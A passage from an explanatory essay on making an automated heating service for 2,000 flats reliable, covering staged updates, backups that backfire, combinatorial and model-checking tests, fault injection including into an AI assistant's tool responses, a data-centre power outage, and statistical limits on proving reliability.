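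The one-in-ten share is invented and could be far too low. All 20 copies of the forecasting model run the same software and use the same weather forecast, so a mistake in either could reach every flat. The zones may also share a login service or a mobile network, and a hard frost affects them all. Staff can cross the boundaries too, for instance by running a command in all 20 zones instead of the one they intended. The barriers can also be faulty, as Microsoft's were.

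Staged updates stop new software from reaching every zone at once. The landlord could update one zone, then four more, then the remaining 15. If staff notice a problem before the second stage, it affects at most 100 flats, and if they notice before the third, at most 500.

This works only if the problem appears while staff are waiting. Suppose a defect matters only on freezing nights, which occur independently on one night in 30. The chance that a week passes without one is:

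(29/30)⁷ ≈ 0.79

A week's trial would miss the defect about 80% of the time and a 60-day trial about 13%, but 60 days is too long to wait for an urgent security patch. Real freezing nights also come in clusters, and a trial in July would include none. The landlord could use short trials for urgent patches and save major changes for early winter, when a few cold nights are likely and one zone is easy to watch.

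Gateways also need a quick way to undo a bad update. Each gateway could keep the previous version and return to it if the new one fails to reach the message service within an hour of being installed. But if that service stopped during the same hour, the gateways would undo a good update, perhaps one that closed a security hole.

The supplier can still replace the assistant's model in every zone on the same night, so the landlord needs a contract that allows the old version to keep running in the other zones while the landlord tests the new one in a single zone.

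### Spare capacity, refusals and manual control

Spare capacity gives a system time to absorb a disturbance, but it is expensive, and managers are often tempted to use it for something else. If half the message service's capacity is idle, for example, connecting another 500 flats looks like a free improvement.

Staffing rules for driverless cars give an idea of how many people remote supervision could require. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, describes new rules in Shanghai for cars in tests and demonstrations. They normally require one remote safety officer per car and allow at most three cars per officer. At that limit, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers, whereas Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet that size. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ, and the guide's compiler used language models and warns that the guide is not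 authoritative.

A cheaper option is to refuse work the system can't finish in time. This would have helped the login service that never caught up after the two-second network fault.

Suppose the service can answer 50 requests a second and accepts a new one only if fewer than 400 are waiting. It immediately refuses the rest, which takes almost no work, and instructs those gateways to try again in 10 seconds. Every accepted gateway gets its answer within eight seconds, before it times out, so 400 connect in each round and all 2,000 are back in under a minute. The limit works whatever caused the gateways to disconnect. But it might also block the engineer who is trying to fix the fault, so staff need a separate way to log in.

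When software can't restore the heating, somebody has to open the valves by hand. Two caretakers who each need 15 minutes per flat can visit eight flats an hour, so a zone of 100 would take more than 12 hours. If ten of those flats have frail tenants, a printed list would let the caretakers visit those first, in 75 minutes. The other tenants could open their own valves if each valve had a knob, which would cost far less than employing more caretakers.

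### When a safeguard makes things worse

Each of these measures adds something that can fail. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. An extra guard might help a thief. Guards may also be less alert if they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, and managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

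The landlord could have the same problems. If two people receive every low-temperature alarm, each may assume that the other has called the tenant. If every flat has a fallback thermostat, managers may decide that testing updates is no longer worth the money. Sagan's argument explains how extra protection can backfire, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

A simple calculation helps with a particular backup. Let *p* be the chance of harm without it, *r* the chance that it fails when needed, and *s* the chance that it causes the harm itself. With the backup, the chance of harm is approximately:

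*pr* + *s*

The backup helps only if the chance that it causes a failure, *s*, is less than the chance that it prevents one, *p*(1 − *r*). Suppose a sensor's battery dies unnoticed in 1% of flats each winter, leaving them cold. A second sensor would prevent 90% of these cases, but fitters put 2% of the new sensors too close to a hot pipe. If the software averages the two readings, the chance of a cold flat rises from 1% to about 2.1%.

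Using the lower of the two readings would fix this, because a sensor near a hot pipe could no longer hide the cold. But the flat would overheat if one sensor were in a draught. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a frail tenant in January, especially with a separate cut-off at 26°C.

A backup is most likely to help if it is simpler than the main system, shares little with it and does nothing until someone needs it. A knob on the valve meets all three conditions. A backup is more likely to cause trouble if it has to agree with the main system or change the same records, as the spare programs in Amazon's outage did. A backup can also hide a fault. If the second sensor keeps the flat warm after the first one dies, nobody may replace the battery, which leaves the flat relying on one sensor again.

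People are a backup too, but they can be a poor one, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then expect those people to take over when the automation can't handle a situation. By then the operators have had little practice, and the situation is probably harder than the ones they used to handle. People are also bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge concluded that very successful automated systems, which rarely need their operators, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

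Suppose the landlord has six caretakers and two failures a year that need one of them to work a valve by hand. Each caretaker will do it about once every three years. Caretakers who walked round the buildings before automation may still remember which radiators stick, but their replacements won't know. More alarms may not help, since Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can overload operators and delay their responses. The landlord could instead have each caretaker run part of a building by hand for a day every autumn.

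This is a good reason to remove functions before adding safeguards. If the landlord removed the open-window and empty-flat rules, which clashed in the open-door example, there would be no need for safeguards against that clash or against undiscovered interactions involving either rule. Reducing the service from 30 parts to 25 would also reduce the number of pairs of parts from 435 to 300.

Removing a function also has drawbacks. The forecasting model may save a lot of gas, and its predictions can reveal a stuck valve. Other parts of the system may also depend on the one removed, as the gateways depended on the table that the maintenance agent deleted. But the landlord should at least ask what each function is worth. The rule about empty flats would be hard to justify for a saving of £2,000 a winter if a mistake could leave a frail tenant at 12°C.

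### The heating service redesigned

The landlord might end up with these changes.

| Change | Failures it limits | A failure it may introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the open-window and empty-flat rules | The clash between them, and any other clash involving either one | A flat with its windows open takes so much heat that its neighbours get cold |
| Let the gateway's thermostat hold 18°C when targets stop, with valves limited to 60% of full flow | Internet faults, expired certificates, cloud outages | On a very cold night, 60% is too little for a single disconnected flat |
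| Make the gateway refuse targets below 16°C unless staff confirm that the flat is empty | Bad forecasts, misread requests, programs that correct each other | Staff mark the wrong flat as empty |
| Fit a separate cut-off at 26°C | Gateway faults, a main sensor that reads too low | A cut-off beside a hot pipe stops the heat to a cold flat |
| Restrict the assistant to the tenant's own flat and count its reductions | Misread repair tickets, a faulty new model | Tenants can't turn the heat down on a warm day |
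| Divide the estate into 20 zones | Overloads and data faults inside one zone | Staff change a setting in 19 zones and forget the other |
| Update one zone first | Defects that appear quickly | Old and new versions interpret the same message differently |
| Make the login service refuse excess requests | Overload when many gateways reconnect | An unlucky gateway is refused again and again |
| Put a knob on every valve and give caretakers a practice day | Most software and communication failures | Somebody leaves a valve under manual control afterwards |

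If the landlord can't afford everything, I would leave the zones for later. Removing the two rules costs little, and the thermostat and the 16°C minimum protect each flat even when the same fault reaches all 2,000.

None of these changes will heat a building whose boiler has broken down. The landlord could keep electric heaters for that, but running 200 of them at 2 kilowatts each would draw 400 kilowatts and might cut off the building's electricity too. Keeping 20 heaters for the frailest tenants would limit the load to 40 kilowatts.

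## Testing combinations and causing failures on purpose

The landlord has to test the redesigned heating service before relying on it, but can't try every combination of conditions. Even ten conditions with two values each, such as mild or freezing weather, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But most software failures seem to depend on only a few conditions at once, so a much smaller set of tests can find most of them.

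### How many conditions a failure needs

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large data system NASA was developing, and counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, for example, the count is two. They then compared the results with earlier studies of other software.

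| Software | What earlier studies found |
|---|---|
| Medical devices recalled in the US | Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions |
| An early web browser and web server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software on a NASA space probe | Testing every pair found over 80% of two types of planning bug, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs |

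Most failures needed a single condition, and none that the researchers could classify needed more than six. A single bad value can do a lot of damage. A zero in one database field crashed the network of the US warship *Yorktown* and disabled the ship. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Cloudflare cleanup job that treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses and caused a six-hour outage. Testers should therefore try each unusual value alone before they test combinations.

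The evidence has gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions would be rare and hard to explain, so it may never produce a usable error report. The software studied was also much simpler than a service that includes a language model. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* still says nearly all failures involve one to six factors. It refers to later studies in which tests covering every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, but it warns that such tests aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

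### Ten conditions in six tests

One test of ten conditions checks 45 pairs at once, so a few tests are enough. The six below cover every pair for a flat in the heating service. A dot means the condition is present.

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing weather | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| No connection to the cloud | | | ● | | ● | ● |
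| Boiler at half output | | | ● | ● | | ● |
| Window open | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| Tenant has asked for extra heat | | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Stale temperature reading | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Old gateway software | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Messages arrive late | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| No weather forecast | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| Low valve battery | | ● | ● | ● | | |

Everything is normal in test 1. Each condition is present in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two of these groups share at least one test, so every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Each group also includes a test that the other lacks, so each condition also occurs without the other. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so an eleventh condition would need a seventh test.

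Covering larger groups takes more tests, but still far fewer than 1,024.

| What the tests cover | Fewest tests for ten conditions |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every group of three | 12 |
| Every group of four | 24 |
| Every combination | 1,024 |

These minimums follow from results given in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011). An article in LogiGear Magazine uses 13 tests for groups of three, one more than necessary. The minimum can be very hard to find. In *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, Hiess and Kampel (2025) ran a computer for almost 512 days to help prove that 17 conditions need 18 tests to cover every group of three. But 18 tests are also enough for 20 conditions, so the number of tests grows slowly as testers add conditions. Testers don't need the exact minimum, and free software can generate a reasonably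 small set.

Suppose a flat gets dangerously cold only when the weather is freezing, the connection is down, the boiler is at half output and a window is open. In the six tests above, any three of these conditions occur together at least once, but all four never do, so the service would pass every test despite the danger. The 12 tests that cover every group of three could also miss it, because four conditions have 16 combinations and 12 tests must miss at least four of them. The 24-test set would find it, but could miss an accident that needs five conditions.

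One condition can also hide the effect of another. Only test 6 combines freezing weather with late messages, but the connection is down in that test, so no messages arrive. The testers would need an extra test of that pair with the connection working.

Most real settings have more than two values. For 20 settings with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of values for each group of four settings might take 20,000 tests. A simulation could run that many, but testers in real flats could not. Testers therefore treat similar values as equivalent and try only one of them, which is risky. In the open-door example, a tester who treated all pauses between 30 and 90 minutes as equivalent might have tried 45 minutes and missed the clash that a 60-minute pause caused.

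The order and duration of events can matter too. In the hospital example, the danger appeared only after a tenant's request had run for a week and then ended. A one-hour test with a request in place would not have revealed it. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that testing combinations may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

### Searching every sequence of events

Model checking is better suited to sequences. A program explores the states that a model of the system can reach, and looks for any that the assessor has forbidden. For the rules in the open-door example, it would work like this:

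1. Describe the flat. The door is open or shut, the valve is open or shut, the target is 19°C or 12°C, and the temperature is normal, cool or below 16°C. Somebody is home or not, and a full hour has passed without heat or not. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 states.
2. Add both companies' rules, along with the relevant physics, such as a flat cooling while its valve is shut in freezing weather.
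3. Define the forbidden states, here any in which somebody is home, the flat is below 16°C and the valve is shut.
4. Start from a normal morning and follow every possible event, then every event that could come next, until the program reaches a forbidden state or runs out of new states.

The program would find the accident and list the events that led to it, so engineers could work out which rule to change.

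In 2018, several research teams used related methods on apps for Samsung SmartThings, a platform that lets household devices follow automatic rules. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) checked 65 apps against 35 safety and security requirements. Nine apps violated a requirement on their own, and combinations of apps produced 11 further violations. In one combination, a smoke-alarm app opened a water valve to run the fire sprinklers, and a leak-detection app then sensed the water and shut off the supply.

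*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) checked 150 apps in 76 set-ups and found 147 violations. Interactions between apps caused 135, and failed devices or connections caused the other 12. One violation needed four apps, so a person would struggle to spot it by reading the code. Users can also create problems. When seven student volunteers set up a thermostat app designed for either a heater or an air conditioner, five connected both, so the app would turn on both in hot weather.

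Apps can also affect one another through the air in a room, as the two heating rules did. Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, found 162 hidden chains of this kind among 185 apps and judged 37 of them highly risky. Tests with a later system, *IoTSafe*, identified only 39 real physical interactions among 130 potential ones. An assessor therefore needs to check potential interactions on real devices before redesigning anything.

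A search that finds no forbidden states doesn't prove that the system is safe. Nguyen and colleagues stored only a short code for each state to save memory, so their search could miss some states. The model of the flat can also be wrong, and the program checks only for states that somebody thought to forbid.

These tools translate an app's fixed rules into a model, but a language model has no such rules. The landlord could work around this by letting the simulated assistant give any command its permissions allow, at any time. If other software limited it to changes of 3°C, the program would try every permitted change in every state. If no sequence led to a forbidden state, a misread request couldn't cause one, provided the model of the flat was accurate. If only the assistant's written instructions limited it, the program would have to allow every possible target and would soon find a sequence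 that left the flat cold. This approach doesn't require predicting what the assistant will do, but it may report sequences that would almost never happen.

### Cutting off one zone

Some problems appear only on real equipment. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and observe the effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a working system. Chaos engineering means causing limited faults in a service that people are using, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to a set of tools at Netflix.

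The landlord could use it to check what happens when the cloud connection fails:

1. Define normal service. In a zone of 100 flats, suppose that at least 98 are usually within 1°C of their targets.
2. Predict the effect. After 30 minutes without a valid target, each gateway should start holding its flat at 18°C, and no flat should fall below 17°C.
3. Cause a limited fault. At 10 a.m. on a day when it is 12°C outside, cut the zone's connection for four hours. Tell the tenants beforehand, keep frail tenants' flats connected and have caretakers in the building.
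4. Stop if harm gets close. Reconnect everybody if a flat falls below 16.5°C or rises above 24°C.
5. Compare the results with the prediction, and with a similar zone that stayed connected.

Step 4 is harder than it looks, because cutting the connection also stops the readings that staff need to decide whether to reconnect it. The landlord would have to fit the flats with temporary thermometers that report some other way. The switch that ends the test must also work without the connection.

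Suppose 97 gateways take over as predicted, but the other three have an old version of the software and leave their valves where they were. Staff can find the fault by comparing each gateway's behaviour with the prediction. If they looked only at temperatures, they might call the test a success, because no flat gets cold on such a mild day. Once they have found the fault, they can check the other 19 zones for the same old version.

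The mild weather protects tenants but limits what the test can reveal. A flat loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so holding it at 18°C takes about a quarter as much heat when it is 12°C outside as when it is −6°C. The test can show that the thermostats take over, but not that valves limited to 60% of full flow keep everybody warm in a hard frost. To check that, the landlord would need a shorter test on a cold day, with staff ready to end it.

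Reconnecting one zone is also a poor test of reconnecting the whole estate, because 100 gateways are too few to overload the login service. Engineers could instead use a program that imitates 2,000 gateways connecting to a test copy of the login service. The copy needs to run on machines similar to those used by the real service. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect behind its November 2026 outage partly because they used less powerful machines.

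### Giving an AI agent bad information

Testers can also inject faults into the information that reaches an AI agent. The heating assistant uses software tools to read temperatures and change targets, so a test program placed between the assistant and those tools can delay, alter or drop the tools' responses.

| Injected fault | Safe response | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns yesterday's temperature | Check the reading's time and request a new one | Tell a cold tenant that her flat is warm |
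| A command works, but the confirmation gets lost | Check the current target before trying again | Raise the target by 2°C twice |
| The tool returns another flat's record | Notice the wrong flat number and stop | Use the neighbour's settings |
| The tool confirms a change that never reached the valve | Check the target at the gateway | Tell the tenant that the heating is on |

A common remedy for the lost confirmation is to make commands idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. "Set the target to 21°C" is idempotent, while "raise the target by 2°C" isn't. But this doesn't solve everything, as the title of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' actions, suggests. If the tenant lowers the target to 18°C before the assistant tries again, the repeated command sets it back to 21°C.

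The choice of faults matters because testers may concentrate on the ones that are easy to imagine. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault injector based on incidents from 1,774 software projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools. The injector can make a fault permanent, temporary or intermittent. The paper concludes that using a larger model does not make an agent more tolerant of faults, so the landlord shouldn't count on a larger model to cope with bad data.

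An agent can also fail when nobody has injected a fault, so testers need to know how often it fails normally. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 275 controlled runs of five agent systems. The benchmark covers ten types of fault, including tool failures, delays, corrupted data and messages sent to the wrong agent, and matches the faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same inputs. If the heating assistant mishandled 8 requests in 100 normally and 20 in 100 with delayed replies, the delay would account for about 12 of the 20 failures. Because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, testers should run each request more than once, both with and without the fault.

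The same benchmark tests whether people or programs can diagnose the failures. The researchers remove the labels that would reveal the injected fault, then compare each diagnosis with the true cause. The landlord could run a similar test by asking an engineer to diagnose a fault without telling her what it was. If the engineer needed three hours on a quiet afternoon, the repair plan for a freezing night should allow at least three hours for diagnosis.

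Detailed records can shorten the search for a failure's cause. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a model's response or a message between two agents, and marks the delayed step in the system's records. Engineers can then follow the delay's effects through later steps. Without such records, a late message between the assistant and the forecasting model might look like a mistake by either one.

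*ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate language-model agents. It is too early to say how well an agent's results on such tests predict its failures in use.

### Generators that did not start

In October 2026, a power failure at a Google data centre in London showed how a backup can fail because of an arrangement that nobody has tested. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* (2026) reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not make card payments for several hours, and that the outage also disrupted remote court hearings. Google Cloud (2026) explains the cause in its incident report:

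1. Two main power feeds, A and B, supplied the building. After a quarterly generator test on 14 October revealed problems, staff disconnected feed B for repairs by opening its circuit breaker. Feed A then carried the whole load.
2. At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable fault outside the building cut off feed A.
3. An automatic controller should have started the diesel generators. But it measured voltage on the grid's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live. It therefore registered a healthy supply and did not start them.
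4. Staff tried to switch the load remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same reading.
5. The backup batteries, which could last about five minutes, ran out. Staff restored power from a standby supply at 7:54, and most services took until about 1 p.m. to recover.

There was a second controller, but it ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so it made the same mistake.

This failure fits the pattern that Kuhn and colleagues found, because it depended on only three conditions: feed A was dead, feed B was live, and feed B's breaker was open. These conditions have eight combinations, and with feed A's breaker closed, the controller would have responded correctly to all but this one. Four tests can cover every combination of any two conditions, but only one of the two possible sets of four includes the combination that failed, while testing all eight would have included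 it.

Even then, engineers would have had to test with the real wiring. If they had only sent the controller a "no power" signal, the generators would presumably have started, because the flaw lay partly in where the sensors were. Generators can also pass a load test even if the controller would fail to start them. In a realistic test, engineers would disconnect feed B, cut feed A and check whether the generators started before the batteries ran out.

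Such a test risks cutting power to the data centre, but staff could have stood by to restore the supply while the batteries lasted. That is much safer than discovering the flaw in a real power cut. After the outage, Google corrected the controller and ran full-load tests that included cutting the active feed. It also had staff practise the new emergency procedure twice per shift and planned to check similar controllers at other sites.

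Timing also matters, because the same test a month earlier, with both breakers closed, would not have revealed the flaw. The dangerous arrangement began when staff disconnected feed B, so that was the time to check the generators' automatic start. Similarly, the landlord should test a building's fallback before switching off one of its boilers for repairs, even if the fallback passed earlier with both running.

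The outage also affected two neighbouring zones that had not lost power. Work moved to them from the failed zone and used up their spare capacity, and some of their services depended on parts of the failed zone. Some customers who had prepared to switch zones could not do so. Anyone who deliberately shuts down one zone should therefore monitor its neighbours too.

### Failures too dangerous to try

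A landlord can't leave a frail tenant in a freezing flat to test the alarm, so the obvious substitute is an empty flat. An empty flat cools faster than an occupied one, because a person at rest gives off roughly 100 watts of heat and cooking adds more. Testing for cold in an empty flat therefore errs on the side of caution, but testing for overheating there could understate the risk.

People also behave differently when they know about a test. Tenants who expect the heating to stop may keep their windows shut or switch on portable heaters. Caretakers may answer an expected alarm at 10 a.m. in two minutes but take an hour to answer an unexpected one at 3 a.m. The landlord can check how caretakers respond to unexpected alarms by occasionally triggering one while the heating works normally, which puts no tenant at risk.

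Choosing some details of a test at random can reveal unexpected problems. If the landlord cuts gateways off at random times, one might lose its connection while installing an update and never restart. But the landlord would find that problem only because lost connections were already on the list of faults to try. Random timing would not add a fault that was missing from the list, such as a sensor that reports the temperature of a hot pipe behind the wall.

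## Using test and operating records to judge what has not been seen

Tests reveal only faults that somebody thought to look for or happened to trigger. Once the heating service has been running for a while, its records provide some evidence about the faults that tests missed. A year without a certain failure limits how often that failure can plausibly happen. If staff keep meeting new kinds of problems, they will probably meet more. Simple arithmetic can turn both observations into estimates, but the estimates are easy to misuse.

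### How much a clean record proves

If a failure has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, an assessor can therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a method known as the rule of three. Any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

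If the assistant handles 1,000 typical requests without misreading any, the upper bound on its misreading rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, though the true rate may be much lower. If it misreads one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the bound rises to roughly 0.5%.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a trial. Suppose none of the 2,000 flats gets dangerously cold in a year. Counting each flat-day as a trial gives 2,000 × 365 = 730,000 trials and a bound of 3/730,000, or about 4 in a million per flat-day. This is reasonable for failures that affect flats separately, such as sticking valve motors. But all the flats share one message service, which has run for only 365 days, so the bound for a failure of that service is 3/365, or about 0.8% a day.

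| Failure | Trials in a clean year | Upper bound | What the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat's valve sticks | 730,000 flat-days | 4 in a million per flat-day | 3 cold flats a year |
| The shared message service stops | 365 service-days | 0.8% per day | 3 failures a year, each affecting 2,000 flats |

A supplier who quoted the smaller figure for the whole service would understate the possible rate of a shared failure by a factor of 2,000. To avoid this, the assessor can identify what would have to fail, then count how many separate copies of it were running.

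Even a count of 365 trials may be too high. If a fault in the message service appears only on freezing nights and the year had 12 of them, there were at most 12 trials. The rule of three gives a slightly high bound for so few trials, but the exact upper bound on the fault's probability is still 22% per freezing night. A fault that appears only when the clocks go forward had just one trial that year.

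### Problems seen only once

The rule of three applies to a failure that somebody has already named. To estimate the chance of a new kind of problem, the landlord can use the log of anomalies. Suppose staff have logged 600 anomalies and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of the 600 are of a kind that appears only once. The chance that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is then about:

12/600 = 2%

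If we removed one entry from the log at random, there would be a 12 in 600 chance that no other entry was of the same kind. The next anomaly is in much the same position as the removed entry, so it has about the same chance of being new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, introduces it through Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher machine. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the estimate works for any mixture of common and rare kinds.

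A related formula estimates how many kinds nobody has seen yet. If 12 kinds have each appeared once and 9 have each appeared twice, there are probably at least 12²/(2 × 9) = 8 more. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species in a forest they have missed.

The 2% depends heavily on how staff sort the log. If they label every sensor problem "sensor fault", fewer kinds will appear only once than if they record a dead battery and a sensor behind a sofa as separate kinds. A new kind may also be harmless, such as a cat sleeping on a gateway. The log also contains only what somebody recognised as odd. In the hospital example, the flat's temperature stayed normal for a week while the two programs pulled further apart, so there would have been nothing to log until the flat went cold.

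### Checking the estimate against real bugs

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these ideas to "fuzzing", which means running a program on millions of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. It treats each path an input can take through the program as a species, and an input that causes a new crash also counts as a new species. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new crash.

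Böhme tested a widely used image library for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs. None caused a crash, but 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After another 12 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. A tester could use these figures to decide whether another day of testing was worth the cost.

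He then ran ten tests of 100 hours on each of six programs. The estimates generally improved as testing went on, but they could be badly wrong early, and the formula for unseen kinds could be too low. For example, after 48 hours on a program that reads XML files, the formula implied a total of roughly 9,900 paths, but by 800 hours the tests had found more than 10,800.

Those checks compared the estimates with paths, which are much more common than bugs. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared the estimates with real crashes in four programs. The Good-Turing estimate was too high, with average relative errors between 124 and 3,557. An error of 124 means the estimate was about 125 times the actual risk.

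This happened partly because most new behaviour isn't a bug, and partly because Good-Turing, when applied to pieces of code, counts each new piece separately even though one unusual input can reach a thousand of them together. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the hundredth test does this, and the estimated probability of finding something new jumps to 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count how many tests contained something seen only once, which gives 0.03. With this correction, the errors on real crashes fell to between about 38 and 348, a big improvement but still a very loose bound.

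Overestimating the chance of reaching new code is safe but prolongs testing. In random tests of the database program SQLite, that chance fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. A tester relying on the Good-Turing estimate would have waited nearly 6 hours for it to fall that low, compared with 7 minutes using the corrected estimate.

The estimate can also understate the risk. Many testing tools adapt by producing more inputs like the ones that have already triggered new behaviour in the program, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard estimates of the risk are substantially too low for such tools. To reach a given level of safety, a tester may have to test for orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests.

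Based on Lee and Böhme, the heating service should count events instead of alarms. If one power cut sets off 200 strange alarms, staff should log one event. The 2021 result gives reason for caution about records from changing conditions. A log from a mild winter, when the estate had 500 flats and no assistant, is a poor guide to the next anomaly in 2,000 flats during a hard frost.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

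Some systems need failure rates so low that confirming them by testing would take too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, the sort of target set for aircraft controls. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

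They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and predicting the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Bugs that often cause failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a military-style command and control system in which increasing testing about 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years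 of running. A fault that rare would probably never appear in a trial in 20 flats, but across 2,000 flats it would appear about once every two and a half years.

Littlewood and Strigini put the value of a clean record another way. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* after running for *t*₀ without failure is:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

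After one winter without a failure, there is only a 50% chance that the next will also be free of failures. After nine such winters, the chance for the tenth is 90%. An assessor usually has other evidence, such as the success of the supplier's earlier products. But even if all eight of a supplier's previous products succeeded, a similar calculation gives only a 90% chance that the ninth will. That calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

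*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software, although the standard's guidance states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

The landlord can accept a higher failure rate than an aircraft maker, but even modest targets take a long time to confirm. Earlier we put the chance of the forecasting model leaving every flat cold at 1 in 10,000 per winter. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 winters without such a failure to support that figure.

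Simulation can make this feasible. The model makes 96 decisions a day for each flat, or 14,400 in a 150-day winter. Simulating one flat for 30,000 winters takes 432 million decisions, which 100 computers could finish in five days if each handled ten decisions a second. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast computers have made much longer tests possible. They point out that there is then reason to doubt the test itself, including whether the program that marks the answers is right. For example, if the simulation omits the valve's open-window rule, none of the 30,000 winters will include the clash that the rule causes.

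They also object to being read as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim of higher reliability is credible. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Engineers can trust a mechanical stop on a valve after much less operating experience than they would need for a language model, because the stop is simple.

### Updates and rare disasters

An update can make old records much less relevant. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They see no way to become confident that a fix introduced no new fault except to run the new version for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. If the assistant's supplier replaces the model every month, the landlord has at most about 30 days of experience with the current one. The bound for a shared failure of that model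 is then 3/30, or 10% a day, however many years the service has been running.

When one part of a system changes, records of the other parts may still be useful. If the gateway's thermostat has had the same software for three years, its record during real disconnections still applies after the supplier changes the assistant. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in parts that rarely change. To use the records this way, staff need to note which version of each part was running at any given time, including when nothing happened.

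Operating records also tend to miss the rare events that do most of the harm. Suppose separate faults leave 30 flats cold each year, and once in 50 years on average a shared failure leaves all 2,000 cold. The shared failure adds an average of 40 cold flats a year, more than half of the total. But ten years of records have an 82% chance of containing no shared failure. A manager who relied on those records would then see an average of 30 cold flats a year when the long-run average was 70, and might spend the whole safety budget on preventing separate faults, such as failed valve motors.

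### Recording near misses

Accidents are too rare for an organisation to learn much from them. Near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, are more common. A useful near-miss record includes whatever prevented the harm, because it may not be there next time. Here is what staff might write if a neighbour discovered the tenant in the open-door example.

| What to record | Example |
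|---|---|
| What happened | The flat fell to 12°C while the tenant, aged 84, was at home |
| How it came to light | A neighbour visited and telephoned the office |
| What prevented harm | The neighbour had a spare electric heater |
| Which safeguards did not act | The low-temperature alarm was set to sound below 12°C |
| Versions in use | Valve software from March, forecasting model from November |
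| Who else was exposed | Nine other occupied flats had a 12°C target that night |

The last row is often the most valuable. Staff had heard about one flat, but they found nine more when they searched the previous night's targets. They can search earlier nights too, to learn whether such accidents are rare or happen weekly.

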